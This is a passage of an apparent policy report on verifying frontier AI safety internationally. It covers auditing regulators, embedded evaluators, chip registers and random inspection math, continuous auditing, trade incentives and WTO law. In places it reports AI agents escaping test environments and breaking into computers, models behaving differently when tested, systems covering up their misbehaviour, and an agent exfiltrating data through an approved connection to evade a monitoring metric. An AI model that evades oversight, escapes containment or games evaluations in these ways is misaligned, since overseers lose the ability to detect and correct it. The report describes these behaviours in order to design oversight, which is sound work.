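Suppose the regulator has the necessary powers, its staff find all the cheating, and it repeated the main tests before the latest release. Its register contains three incidents, all reported on time. The auditors then ask the regulator to compare the register with the developer's security log. The regulator's own staff can do this while the auditors watch, with technical details removed so no trade secrets reach a foreign government. They find two more incidents, one the developer reported after nine days and one it never reported.

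The regulator also shows the auditors a stern letter about weak containment, but it never checked whether the developer improved anything. The state therefore fails the questions on incidents and on correcting problems, and scores 3 out of 5, or 60 percent. It would have scored 100 percent if the auditors had looked only at documents.

Suppose a second state passes four questions and scores 80 percent, but its regulator has no power to stop a release. It scores higher than the first state, yet it could not stop its developer from publishing a dangerous model. A certificate should therefore require the power to stop a release, whatever the state's score on the other questions.

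The United States would have trouble passing such an audit because federal testing is voluntary. If the body refused it a certificate, most of the world's frontier models would come from an uncertified state, but a certificate granted anyway would mean little. The most practical option would be a conditional certificate that sets public deadlines, like those in FATF's action plans, and expires if the state misses them.

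### Few developers, fast change and no accident statistics

An aviation auditor can look through dozens of licences, but a country may have only one frontier developer, which releases two important models a year. If a regulator handles 80 percent of its cases properly, an auditor who checks 20 cases has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.8^20), but one who checks two has only a 36 percent chance (1 − 0.8^2). AI auditors would therefore have to examine every case, and in much more depth.

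A regulator is also less independent when its country has only one developer. An aviation authority that grounds one airline can leave others flying, whereas an AI regulator that stops a release may hold back the country's entire frontier industry. Its staff may have worked for that company or hope to work there. The auditors should interview staff without their superiors present and check whether ministers have overruled the regulator.

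Audits are slow. ICAO carried out 20 activities in 2025, and at that rate it would need almost ten years to reach each of its members once. Its auditors recorded 2,862 new findings that year, while states closed only 985. ICAO is considering time limits on old audit results. For AI, even a two-year-old result could describe a regulator that had never tested the current kind of model.

Because there are few developers, the body could make yearly visits to the few states that host them and check the others less often. Between visits, states could send in new laws, staff numbers and evaluation records, much as they update their files on ICAO's online system. A large loss of staff or a serious incident should trigger an early visit. Finding auditors would be difficult. ICAO relies on a roster of 114, many of them on loan from governments, and far fewer people understand frontier models than aircraft.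 But ordinary auditors can check laws, budgets and deadlines, leaving the specialists to examine the evaluations.

The lack of accident statistics is harder to overcome. Suppose a developer has a serious incident every five years on average under good oversight, and every two and a half years under poor oversight. If incidents occur at random, the chance of three years without one is about 55 percent under good oversight and 30 percent under poor. The auditors could therefore infer little about the quality of the regulator from a clean record.

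Near-misses are more common than actual incidents and would provide more data, but counting them could penalize honest regulators. A regulator that searches carefully will record more near-misses than one that waits for the developer to report them. The auditors should therefore judge how the regulator found each near-miss and what it did next, and they should investigate further if the register is empty.

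## How developers and data centres could be checked

An audit of a regulator is only as reliable as the evidence the regulator has about the developers it oversees. Regulators can collect this evidence by methods ranging from sending a company a questionnaire to inspecting its data centres. More intrusive methods usually produce evidence that is harder to fake, but they also expose more of the company's secrets.

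| Method | Main evidence | Who sees it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | A developer's description of its own practices | The public | In use, voluntary at the international level |
| Incident reports | Logs and an explanation of a failure | A regulator, sometimes the public | Compulsory in the EU and California |
| Third-party audits | Internal records and answers from staff | The auditor; the public may get an edited report | In use, mostly voluntary |
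| Government evaluations | Results of tests on a model | A government institute and the developer | In use; the EU can compel them |
| Embedded evaluators | Daily work inside the company | The evaluators; the public may get a redacted report | Early practice at Anthropic, a pledge from OpenAI |
| Cluster monitoring | Chip registers, usage reports, power use | A government or international body | A few parts exist, the rest is research |
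| On-site inspection | Chips, buildings and staff | Inspectors | Routine for nuclear sites, only proposed for AI |

### What developers report about themselves

The main international self-reporting scheme covers a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7 countries agreed in 2023 through the Hiroshima process. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, collects companies' reports on how they apply the code. The first round began in February 2025 and produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page. Perset and Fialho Esposito compared how 20 of the reporting organisations identify and manage risks.

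On 28 May, the OECD (2026) launched a new questionnaire for the latest round, with separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or only use them. Reports that arrived by 1 September will inform the next review. By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to take part, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, as well as a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator RATP. Anthropic and Google were not on the list, although CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* names both among the companies that pledged to join the first round. They could still have reported later.

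Nobody outside the company has to confirm what it reports. Organisations attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, and CADE notes that the OECD does not endorse or certify those it lists. Observatorio Global UDLAP summarises advice given after the first round, which was to make the reports easier to compare and to separate what companies do from what they intend to do. A company may write that it tests AI agents in isolated environments without disclosing how often the isolation failed. A better form would include questions about how many tests the company ran, how many agents got out and when an outsider last checked. Even a vague report has some use, because an auditor can compare it with the company's records.

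Incident reports also come from the company, but each concerns a specific event that leaves logs and often has a victim. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that, to investigate such events, METR recommends reading the agents' transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour. METR examined the Hugging Face break-in with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and is now investigating intrusions by Anthropic's models.

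A developer can report only the incidents it notices. METR lists two exercises from 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's own agents. The outsiders found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. In October METR warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of their misbehaviour.

Regulators could therefore test the monitoring as well as count the reports. Suppose an evaluator stages 50 harmless violations and the company's monitoring catches 40 of them, or 80 percent. If the company reports eight real violations, the true number is probably about 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10. This assumes that real violations are as easy to spot as staged ones. The estimate would be too low if an agent conceals its violations.

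Employees may know about incidents that their company has missed or kept quiet. The European Commission has opened a confidential channel for them, according to WSOC-TV's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Hungary wants a network of national contact points for cases where a developer loses control of a model, as Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports. Such a network would warn other countries faster, but it would not help anyone find an incident that the developer overlooked.

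### Audits that repeat themselves

In a third-party audit, an outside organisation examines a company's records against a set of requirements. Its findings depend heavily on what it is allowed to see. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it read five passages that the public version left out, saw a draft of the company's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark the conclusions that rest on non-public evidence, so readers know which ones they cannot check themselves.

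Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that external evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it. Charnock and colleagues propose a common way to classify access so that companies and regulators can compare arrangements. An international standard could go further and require a minimum, such as four weeks with the version the company plans to release, another version that does not refuse dangerous requests, and the company's own test results.

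An audit also goes out of date. If a developer updates a system every month, an annual audit examines one version in twelve. ETSI, a European standards organisation, has published a specification for continuous auditing, TS 104 008, in which the assessment is repeated throughout the system's life because the system is expected to change. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes how it works.

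The company gathers the requirements that apply to its system from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies. It then turns each requirement into metrics that software can measure, and sets a threshold for each metric. An assessment cycle starts either on a schedule or after an event, such as a model update, a change in the incoming data or a drop in performance. In each cycle, software collects evidence from logs, test results, model parameters and data samples, compares it with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status.

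Suppose a standard requires developers to keep agents inside their test environment. The developer could use software to count connections from that environment to outside computers, with the threshold set at zero. The software runs this check every night and after every change to the model or the network. If an engineer opens a route to the internet by mistake and an agent uses it, the software finds the connection in the logs, changes the requirement's status to non-conforming, and links to the log entry. The engineer closes the route, and the software checks on its next run that the connections have stopped. An annual audit might have taken place months before the mistake and found nothing wrong.

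The company can assess the results itself or give an external auditor access to the evidence through a secure connection. A certification body can use the same evidence, so that a certificate reflects the current system. Each system also has named people responsible for reducing its risks, which makes it harder for a company to leave nobody in charge of dealing with a bad result.

The weakness is that the company being audited chooses the metrics and runs the equipment. In the example, an agent that smuggled data out through an approved connection would not change the count. The quality dimensions that Help Net Security lists, such as accuracy, privacy and cybersecurity, concern more ordinary failures than helping someone make a weapon. The standards body would have to write its own metrics for frontier risks, and an outside auditor should check how the software collects the evidence. Continuous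 auditing suits requirements with a countable result, but is less suited to deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which takes human judgement.

### Tests by governments

A government institute can run its own tests on a model instead of relying on the developer's results. In November 2024, the US and British institutes published their first joint pre-release evaluation, of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90 percent of non-expert cyber tasks and 36 percent of apprentice-level ones. The testers also got answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

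Those tests depended on the company's consent, which the EU's AI Office no longer needs. In July 2026 the Commission announced 38 more staff for the office. WSOC-TV reports that the Commission can also interview company employees during an investigation and cut off a company's access to the EU market. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties in the United States too, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. According to The Decoder, he wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw a model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft.

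Even compulsory tests examine only one version of a model on one date. They do not show whether the company uses a more capable version internally, or whether its engineers follow their own written safety procedures. Models can also detect some tests and behave differently in them, so a good result does not prove that a model will behave well in ordinary use.

### Evaluators inside the company

One partial solution is to place evaluators inside AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes this as the first of three steps to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The evaluators would have lasting access like an employee's, check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).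 Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Altman then said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

An auditor might read a policy that requires isolated test environments. An embedded evaluator could check the network settings on a day they chose, ask the engineer about any changes and find out whether anyone had ignored a warning.

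In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

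Other evaluators get less access. Those at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. At this level, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

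The redactions matter because the facts a company most wants to protect can also be the ones a reviewer needs to judge the risk. Shortly before METR's access began, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish, although Anthropic later became more flexible. A public objection at least lets readers know that something is missing. It would be better if a regulator with security clearance could read the passage and decide whether the company had a good reason to remove it.

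Independence is a further problem, since the companies choose their evaluators. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, but is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. METR could probably afford this, as it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

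The six evaluators also cannot read everything. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects the evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. This is one consultant's opinion, but the workload is a real problem. The evaluators could manage it better by following a few randomly chosen projects from first safety review to release than by skimming every report.

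Evaluators with more access would still be judging the company by its own criteria. Martino Lena points out that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, and relied mainly on the model's alignment instead. An embedded evaluator might see the discussion behind this decision, but without an outside standard for how reliable the monitoring must be, the evaluator could only report what the company decided.

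Hungary wants governments to take over the checking of AI developers. Its science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said on 1 December 2026 that developers' voluntary promises were not enough. 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) describes his proposed Frontier AI Safety Team, a group of EU experts who could help develop and test the most advanced models, assess the risks, and slow or stop work they considered dangerous. The proposal also calls for evaluators who already have security clearance. The proposal is not yet law, and most of the companies it concerns develop their models outside the EU.

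Giving embedded evaluators the power to stop a project would make their warnings hard to ignore, but it could also make engineers less candid with them. The evaluators could instead report to a regulator, which would hear the company's reply before deciding whether to stop the project. A short emergency suspension could cover cases that cannot wait.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also wants legislation to require embedded evaluators. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists his other proposals, including risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. A law requiring embedded evaluators would fix the main weakness of the present arrangement, which is that a company can set the terms of access and could end it when it becomes inconvenient.

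### Monitoring computing clusters

All these methods assume that the regulator knows about the developer and the model. To find a secret training run, it would have to start from the hardware. The largest runs are hard to hide. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the largest possible run in 2030 would need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. The chips also come from a supply chain in which many steps have only one to three companies, while the goods that nuclear exporters control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

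Belfield would therefore give every advanced chip a unique number and record each sale, with random audits to confirm that the chips are where their owners claim. Data centre operators would also send auditors anonymised reports on how customers use the chips. Even without private data, these reports can show that a customer's account of its computing is implausible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations.

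Some of this already happens for other reasons. Cloud companies commonly collect limited information about their customers' workloads, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes. When Belfield wrote, a US executive order also required companies to notify the government of large data centres and training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. No international register of AI chips exists.

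A usage report could be false, so researchers have looked for ways to check it on the chips themselves. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* combines three measures. Software built into each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, a short code that changes if the weights change but does not reveal them. The developer keeps a detailed record of every large training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Finally, governments track chip sales so that nobody can collect a large number of unmonitored chips.

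An inspector would pick some chips, read their fingerprints and ask the developer to match each fingerprint to a declared training run. To check a match, the inspector could have a trusted computer repeat a short part of that run and see whether it produced the same weights. If a fingerprint matched no declared run, the chip would have done work that the developer had not declared.

Belfield describes a simpler check, also from Shavit's work, in which an auditor sends a mathematical problem to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the customer's secrets. But a busy chip may be doing legitimate work, so the auditor would have to compare the result with the usage reports.

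These chip-level methods are still being researched. They would work only if developers could not alter the built-in software or fake a convincing training record, and if repeating the training gave results close enough to compare. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the proposed technical body would be asked to develop better ways of monitoring chips.

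### A random check of 300 chips

An inspector would not need to check every chip. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and a developer secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1 percent. Ten thousand chips could train the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example in about 84 days. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99 percent chance of not being part of the run, so the chance that 300 checks find at least one that is would be:

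1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The number of checks needed depends on the share of the country's chips used in the secret run, not on the size of the stock. If the stock were ten million chips and the run used 100,000 of them, 300 checks would still be enough. If the run still used only 10,000 chips, or 0.1 percent of the stock, the inspector would need about 3,000 checks.

The result also assumes that every check is reliable and that all chips are in the register. If f is the share of registered chips in the secret run, d is the chance that a check recognises such a chip, and n is the number of checks, the chance of finding at least one is:

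1 − (1 − f × d)^n

| Secret run | Chance that a check recognises a chip | Checks | Chance of finding the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of registered chips | 100% | 300 | 95% |
| 1% of registered chips | 50% | 300 | 78% |
| 0.1% of registered chips | 100% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% of registered chips | 100% | 3,000 | 95% |
| Only unregistered chips | 100% | Any number | 0% |

Stored fingerprints could reveal a run that ended last month, but setting a chip a mathematical problem can reveal one only while the chip is busy, so spreading the checks over the year would be much better than making them all on one day. If the inspector made all 300 checks on one random day of the year, that day would fall within the 84-day run only 23 percent of the time, and the overall chance of finding the run would drop to about 22 percent.

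Checks can also raise false alarms. If a check wrongly flagged one compliant chip in a thousand, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm about 26 percent of the time. If a single chip is flagged, inspectors should therefore run more checks at the same site before anyone accuses the developer.

### Signals from outside the chips

Governments can also monitor a data centre without access to its chips, since its power use, heat and network traffic give some clues about the work inside. The draft treaty would limit how quickly chips can exchange data, because training usually needs far more communication between chips than inference (running a finished model to answer requests).

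Suppose groups of chips train the example model together and store each of its 400 billion parameters in two bytes. A full update is then 800 gigabytes, which takes 800 seconds to send over a link that carries one gigabyte per second. If training takes a million steps and the groups exchange an update after each one, communication alone would take about 25 years. The same link could easily carry written answers to users.

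A developer could get around the limit by exchanging updates less often. One exchange every 500 steps would reduce the 25 years to about 18 days, if the model still learned well. The limit would therefore have to change as training methods improved, and it would also slow some legitimate computing.

### On-site inspection and the nuclear model

Inspectors who enter a data centre can count its chips, compare their numbers with the register and look for signs of tampering. They can also check the building against its plans. The IAEA calls this design information verification, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using it to make sure a data centre has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. Inspectors could choose other sites to visit by using satellite and infrared images, news reports, social media posts and documents from companies that supply data centres.

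An inspection can confirm where chips are, but it may miss that they trained a non-compliant model the week before and that the developer has since moved the model elsewhere. Interviews with staff can reveal some of what an inspection misses. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), interviews and whistleblower programmes are especially useful, and models that a company keeps secret and uses only internally are harder to monitor than those it has released.

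Several proposals take the IAEA as their model. Belfield's International AI Agency, for example, would check compliance and also promote research and shared benefits, as the IAEA does.

The IAEA's safeguards start with a declaration. A state without nuclear weapons that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must account for its nuclear material, and inspectors check the account by counting, weighing and measuring. They use seals and cameras between visits. For each site and period, they calculate:

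unaccounted material = opening stock + material received − material sent out − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40, sends out 30 and ends with 109, one kilogram is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon. Measurements are never perfect, and at a plant that handles 800 kilograms a year, an uncertainty of 1 percent could hide the loss of that much.

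The same calculation works better for chips, because inspectors can count them exactly. If a data centre starts with 20,000 chips, receives 5,000, scraps 1,000 and has 23,900 at the end, 100 are missing. Inspectors can use serial numbers to identify them.

The comparison with nuclear inspections fails for software. Stealing plutonium reduces the stock that inspectors measure, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the inventory shows no loss. Enrichment plants leave tiny particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth, whereas a deleted training log may leave no trace. A chip used to forecast the weather can also be used to train a dangerous model later the same day. The amount of plutonium needed for a simple weapon is fairly stable because it depends on physics, while the computing needed for a dangerous model falls every year.

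Nuclear inspections also show the danger of checking only what a state declares. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites the IAEA was inspecting. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in the states that accept it. An AI body would face the same risk even with a perfect register of declared chips, so it would need satellite images, supplier records and informants from the beginning.

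The draft treaty's checks are stricter than any current nuclear inspection. If its technical body could not rule out that chips were being used for prohibited training, their owners would have to switch them off, and inspectors or approved devices would continually confirm that they stayed off. This might make sense for an agreement meant to prevent superintelligence. A standards body that permits frontier models and wants to know whether developers have tested them properly can learn more from audits and embedded evaluators. It needs a chip register mainly to make sure it knows about all the developers.

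### Secrets and smaller training runs

Any outsider who sees a developer's secrets could leak them. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed its computers, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. If five outside organisations each had a 2 percent chance of leaking secrets in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 percent. This is a good reason to give a few evaluators deep access and the others only what they need.

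Technology may eventually reduce the number of people who have to see confidential information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that AI systems could check a company's code and report only whether it complied, though both sides would have to trust the system doing the checking. The paper also recommends keeping AI data centres separate from sensitive military sites, because a government is much more likely to admit inspectors if they won't see anything else it wants to hide.

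Smaller and more scattered training runs are harder to detect. If a developer splits its 10,000 chips among ten ordinary data centres, satellite images may show nothing unusual. Random checks of registered chips would still work, because the run uses the same share of them wherever they are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that whistleblowers and tracking chip sales could also work even with relatively small clusters.

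But none of this stops training runs from needing fewer chips over time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, the developer could train an equally capable model in the same time with about 1,700 chips after one year and 280 after two. To keep a 95 percent chance of finding the run in a stock of a million chips, the inspector would need about 1,800 checks after one year and 10,800 after two. That many checks might be feasible if they were automatic, but not if inspectors had to visit each chip.

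## Why states and companies would join and comply

Inspectors can check developers and chips only in countries that let them in, and a government may have reasons to keep them out. When some states make their developers test dangerous models and hold back the worst, people in states without such rules become safer too. But only the states with rules pay for regulators and wait longer for new models. A state that stays out gets much of the safety without these burdens, which economists call free-riding, and it may also attract developers who want to avoid the tests.

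The temptation is greater when a government believes that its security depends on leading in AI. In November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that American developers' technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that thinks this way would see months of testing as a security risk.

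An agreement has to offer states something they can get only by joining, or threaten to take away something they already have. The main candidates are technical help, a better reputation, and access to markets, chips and advanced models.

### Conditional market access

Trager and colleagues propose that members admit AI products only if the international organisation has certified every jurisdiction in the supply chain. A member would refuse a chatbot trained in an uncertified state, as well as any product another company built on that chatbot. Members could also stop exporting chips and models to uncertified states.

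Countries already ban foreign airlines over poor oversight in much the same way, and China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they meet ICAO standards. Trager and colleagues also cite research finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. This may overstate the effect, because governments may attach trade penalties mainly to agreements they already intend to keep.

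Trade bans have a free-rider problem of their own. A member that punishes a rule-breaking state loses some trade, so each member would prefer to leave the punishment to the others. To deal with this, the plan would let a state keep its certificate after a transition period only if its own law barred AI products from uncertified states.

For example, a member might gain $500 million a year by buying AI services from an uncertified state, and $3 billion a year by selling its own services to other members. Under an ordinary agreement, it could quietly keep buying. Under this one, it would first have to change its law, and would then lose its certificate and the $3 billion a year. Members normally have to act together to enforce an agreement, but this one would be enforced unless they acted together to prevent it.

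The threat of losing a certificate works only if the organisation carries it out, and its council may hesitate when the offender is powerful. Withdrawal could be automatic unless two-thirds of the council voted to suspend it. Trager and colleagues point out that a similar requirement has worked well in parts of maritime regulation, but they expect the stricter version to need more political will at the start.

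### When joining pays

Whether the threat works depends on how much of a state's trade goes to members. A state that considers only the economics will join if:

E × m × s > C

E is the yearly value of the economy's exports that use AI, and s is the share of them that goes to members. m is the fraction of each blocked sale's value that the economy loses, since companies can sell some products elsewhere. C is the yearly cost of compliance, including delayed releases. The numbers below are invented, with E at $20 billion, m at 0.3 and C at $1.5 billion.

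| Members' share of the state's AI exports | Yearly loss from staying out | Yearly cost of joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.6 billion | $1.5 billion | Stay out |
| 25% | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | No difference |
| 50% | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | Join |
| 75% | $4.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Join |

A state with a frontier developer might put the cost of joining at $5 billion, because it would give up part of its lead. It would join only if members bought more than 83 percent of its AI exports. If it put the cost above $6 billion, no import ban could persuade it to join.

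A small state with $1 billion in AI exports could lose at most $300 million by staying out, so it would not pay $1.5 billion to join. But if the organisation monitored the state's few companies on its behalf and the cost fell to $50 million, joining would be worth the cost once members bought about 17 percent of those exports.

Each new member also means that the remaining states lose more by staying out. Suppose the founders make up 30 percent of the world market and five other states make up 14 percent each. The five will join once members hold 25, 40, 55, 70 and 85 percent of the market, respectively. The first joins at once, which raises the members' share to 44 percent and brings in the second, and so on until all five are members. If the founders had only 20 percent, none of the five would join.

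The process can also reverse. If a founder with 20 percent of the market left the complete group, the members' share would drop to 80 percent, the most reluctant state would leave, and the other four would follow. Trager and colleagues warn that if a few key markets left, they could set off such a cascade and leave a weaker agreement, or none.

### Software and missing members

Customs officers can stop physical goods more easily than software. In forestry, auditors follow certified wood through every company that handles it, but if an engineer uses an uncertified chatbot to help design a pump, the pump will show no trace of it. Anyone can also download an open-weight model from abroad. The ban should therefore begin with paid access to models from known developers and exclude ordinary goods.

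A bigger problem arises if the United States stays out. Members that enforced the ban would cut their own companies off from most of the leading models, while American developers would lose only their sales in member states. If the club were small, the ban could easily harm its members more than it harmed those developers.

The EU already places conditions for market access on the developer, whatever the developer's home government does, and the European Commission can remove a company from the market. Such pressure can reach far beyond the EU, as Trager and colleagues refer to effects of its privacy law on company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries. The EU's method puts little pressure on a foreign government, but it doesn't punish a careful developer for its government's carelessness.

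The standards body could combine the two methods. A developer from an uncertified state could sell to members if it let one of their regulators test its models and inspect its safety records. States would then have less reason to seek certification, a drawback that Trager and colleagues recognise when they discuss monitoring companies directly. But members could keep using American models while they waited for the US government to join.

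### Whether trade law allows the ban

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) normally may not treat one member's products worse than another's. A ban that depends on where a developer trained its model appears to do that. Trager and colleagues concede that lawyers can dispute whether trade law covers AI, but assume it does and argue that the ban would still be legal.

The paper's main argument is that the WTO agreements on goods and services let states restrict trade to protect life or health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a cover for protectionism. To decide whether a restriction is necessary, WTO judges consider how important its purpose is, how much it contributes to that purpose, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. According to the paper, preventing serious AI risks would probably count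 as an important purpose, but how much a ban contributes to it and whether there are reasonable alternatives would depend on how states design the ban.

An international standard would help show that a state's AI rules are real safety rules and not favouritism, because the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade uses such standards to distinguish the two. That agreement covers only goods, though, and companies usually sell access to AI models as a service.

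The exporting state's best argument would be that members could test the model instead of judging the country it came from. Members could reply that testing a finished model would reveal little about how it was developed. For instance, a test in 2026 would not have shown whether agents had escaped from an earlier evaluation.

One dispute the paper cites shows how a ban could fail. In 2005 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that US restrictions on online gambling were necessary to protect public morals. The United States still lost part of the case because it had not shown that it applied the same restrictions to American companies taking bets on horse races. A state that barred uncertified foreign models while its own developers skipped the tests would have the same problem.

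The agreements also let states protect their essential security interests, but this exception has limits. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the US claim that national security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to a court that had no judges left, so the ruling had no practical effect. Retaliation is therefore a greater danger than a legal defeat, because a powerful exporter could respond to the ban with tariffs on cars or wine.

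### Access to chips

Few suppliers make advanced chips, so a refusal to sell them can seriously harm the buyer. Existing export control groups for weapons technology have a "no undercut" policy, under which members avoid selling what another member has refused to sell. An AI agreement could copy this policy.

The United States already restricts chip exports, mainly to keep its lead. On 16 November 2026 it tightened the rules for China again, including for foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the government also increased its scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries.

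China has responded to the restrictions by building its own chips, so it may need the restricted ones less the longer the restrictions last. Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy under licence, though he thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind. According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), Nvidia told investors that its exclusion from the Chinese market had helped competitors attract more customers and developers.

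Export controls on chips also give China no reason to adopt safety standards, because adopting the standards would not lift the controls. Trager and colleagues likewise expect certification to be only one of several conditions for buying chips. Offering chips would work much better with countries that have no chip industry and no rivalry with the supplier, provided that they could rely on being allowed to buy chips once certified.

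### Altman's forum and access to advanced models

In the Financial Times on 1 July 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a US-led forum that would also reward those who follow its standards with access to AI technology. The forum would include government representatives and independent experts, and it would protect developers from commercial pressure to race. SiliconANGLE reports that Altman compared it with the rules for aviation and finance and with the IAEA, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported while building up their nuclear arsenals.

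The offer would appeal most to countries that cannot build such models. The June order that made Anthropic withdraw two models showed how suddenly foreign users can lose access, so a reliable promise of access would be valuable. But the order also shows why these countries might doubt the promise, since a foreign hospital system could follow every safety rule and still lose its software because of a trade dispute with Washington.

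Those countries would also be following rules that others wrote. The US government and American developers would have the most influence in the forum and would control the reward. China's president, Xi Jinping, raised a related concern in Shanghai later that month, when he opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above others'. American allies want some freedom too. After the Paris meeting in November, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer cooperation on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews (2026).

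Open models would give countries an alternative to joining the forum. At a summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for applications based on open-source programs, which anyone can download and change (Aktuálně.cz, *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*). In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), expects open models to come ever closer to today's frontier. If he is right, the forum could reward its members only with access to the newest systems, which are also the riskiest to share.

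Lehane also wrote that the United States must establish credible standards at home if it wants to lead abroad. US federal law does not currently impose the rules that the country would be asking others to accept. Analysts at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, advised the G7 to accept the industry's help only if the resulting agreement was enforceable. A fairer forum would guarantee access to every state that complied and let an independent panel, rather than the supplier's government, decide disputes.

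### Technical help and reputation

Training and shared monitoring would let a state without frontier developers comply at low cost, but they would give its government little reason to accept a rule it dislikes.

States can also get help from China. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, along with cooperation through the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. A country could accept help from both China and the standards body. But if China didn't require countries to follow safety rules in return, the standards body could not rely on training alone to attract members.

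Reputation matters more to companies. Certified wood can sell for a higher price because buyers trust its origin, and a bank might prefer a model from a country with a good regulator. Lehane argues that a technical lead is worth little if people and governments don't trust the technology enough to use it. But customers mostly reward safety that protects them. A company looking for a cheap coding assistant may not care whether the assistant's developer had test agents that broke into someone else's computers. Developers have a stronger reason to comply when the rules also bind their rivals.

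### The Paris Call

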